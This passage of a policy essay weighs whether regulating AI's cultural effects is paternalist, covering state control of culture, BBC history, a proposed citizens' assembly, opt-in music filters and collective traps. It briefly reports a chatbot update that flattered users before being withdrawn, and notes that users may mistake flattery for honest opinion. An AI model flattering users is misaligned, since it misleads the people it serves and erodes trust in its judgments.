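Voters can remove a government, while users cannot remove a company's management. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect people from harmful AI culture could weaken democratic accountability. Voters judge a government by what they have read and heard, and by what they have learned to care about. A government that decides which culture may circulate can therefore influence how voters judge it.

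Kulveit and colleagues also expect states to depend less on their citizens as AI takes over work and taxes on wages bring in less revenue. Governments would then gain power over culture just as they had less reason to use it well.

The warning applies most strongly to officials who decide which songs people may hear, as the Nazis did when they banned jazz. It applies much less to a law that requires labels on AI songs, or six months' notice before a company withdraws a chatbot. Officials can enforce such rules without judging any song or chatbot.

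A law that restricts only companies can still be paternalist towards their customers. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts only manufacturers but is meant to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. A ban on flattering chatbots would be paternalist in the same way if it were meant to protect adults who knowingly prefer them.

States can also influence culture by paying for it. British broadcasting shows that this influence depends heavily on whether people have alternatives. John Reith, later the BBC's first director-general, wrote in 1924 that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". The BBC then had no legal competitor in Britain, so Reith could act on this view without persuading anyone who disagreed. In the 1930s, many listeners who found the BBC's Sundays too solemn tuned in to Radio Luxembourg, a commercial station broadcasting from abroad.

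Commercial television began in Britain in 1955, and legal commercial radio in 1973. From then on, the BBC mainly added programmes to what the market offered, and anyone who disliked its idea of good culture could change channels. Viewers still had to pay a licence fee, but like a tax that funds a park, the fee isn't paternalist if it is meant to serve people who want the programmes. Public funding can still be elitist, because spending on opera and orchestras often makes everyone pay for what a well-educated minority enjoys.

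Subsidies can also preserve things that individual choices would destroy. A grant could keep the weekly band playing in a bar through a few bad years, so that people who would miss it still have somewhere to go. In 1946 Britain gave a separate body, the Arts Council, the job of choosing which artists to fund, so that ministers wouldn't choose them. This reduces the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe but doesn't remove it, since the government still sets the council's budget.

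### Citizens with binding powers

Sahoo wants a permanent citizens' assembly to set the standard. A lottery would pick its members, with guaranteed seats for linguistic minorities, Indigenous peoples and other communities that governments have often ignored. The assembly's decisions would bind regulators, subject to court review. Companies would have to show that a new class of cultural AI was safe before releasing it.

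Sahoo works through the example of an AI companion app. One community might worry that users will become emotionally dependent on it, and another that people will stop asking their relatives for advice. After the assembly decided what it would accept, regulators would write the rules. They might forbid designs that exploit loneliness, or require the app to refer users who show signs of long-term dependence to human help.

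Whether these rules are paternalist depends on their purpose. Limits meant to protect users from dependence are paternalist towards any user who hasn't agreed to them. Limits meant to keep grandparents in their role as advisers aren't paternalist, because they are for the grandparents' sake rather than the users'. But a lonely person could fairly ask why they should give up a companion to preserve other people's customs.

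An assembly chosen by lot resembles the public, but that may not help a small minority. If one person in a thousand is attached to a particular chatbot, a random assembly of 100 people has about a 90% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Sahoo's reserved seats are for cultural communities, and the users of a chatbot might not count as one. The assembly could invite these users to give evidence, but they would have no vote.

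Approval before release would also have done little about GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. An assembly in early 2024 would therefore have judged a general assistant, before anyone knew how attached people would become to it. The flattering update was a new version of a product already in use, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, whereas Sahoo's assemblies would work in 18-month cycles. They would be better suited to setting lasting rules, such as how much notice companies owe people before withdrawing a chatbot.

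Sahoo offers a proof that a new class of AI can cause no cultural disempowerment while it awaits approval. The claim is true only because nobody may use the AI yet, so people also miss any good it would have done them.

### Filters, and traps that filters leave in place

In October 2026 Deezer introduced a switch that lets users filter out AI music. The switch almost completely avoids the charge of paternalism, because listeners apply their own standards, the music stays available to everyone else, and anyone who regrets using the filter can turn it off in seconds.

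The company still decides what counts as AI music. Deezer's figures concern fully AI-generated tracks, but a listener may also want to avoid songs that people wrote with a lot of help from AI. The default setting matters too, because many people never change it. A company could avoid deciding for its users by asking each of them to choose when they sign up.

Filters also mainly help people who already know they want them. OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, but someone who mistakes flattery for an objective opinion has no reason to lower these settings.

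Collective traps, like the one Bursztyn and colleagues found among TikTok users, are a bigger problem for filters. A button that hides TikTok from one student does only what the student could already do by deleting the app. Similarly, a listener who filters out AI songs can't bring back the town trumpeter's audience.

A group could get out of a trap by agreeing to leave only if enough members do. Suppose each of 30 classmates can promise to block an app for one term, on the condition that at least 20 of them promise. The block starts only when the twentieth person signs up, so nobody risks leaving almost alone. It then lasts the whole term, so nobody can go back early. The block takes away an option from everyone who signed up, but it isn't paternalist towards them, because they agreed to it.

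If the school instead blocked the app for the whole class, it would also restrict the ten who hadn't signed. It might do so for the sake of the other twenty, who still miss out as long as some classmates use the app. That wouldn't be paternalist either, but the ten would lose something they enjoy, so the school would have to show that the rule's benefits justified that loss.

The school could ask the pupils to put a value on the rule. If the twenty would each pay $24 for it and the ten would each want $30 to accept it, the gains would exceed the losses by $180. The class could also vote again at the end of term, when everyone would know what it was like to live without the app.
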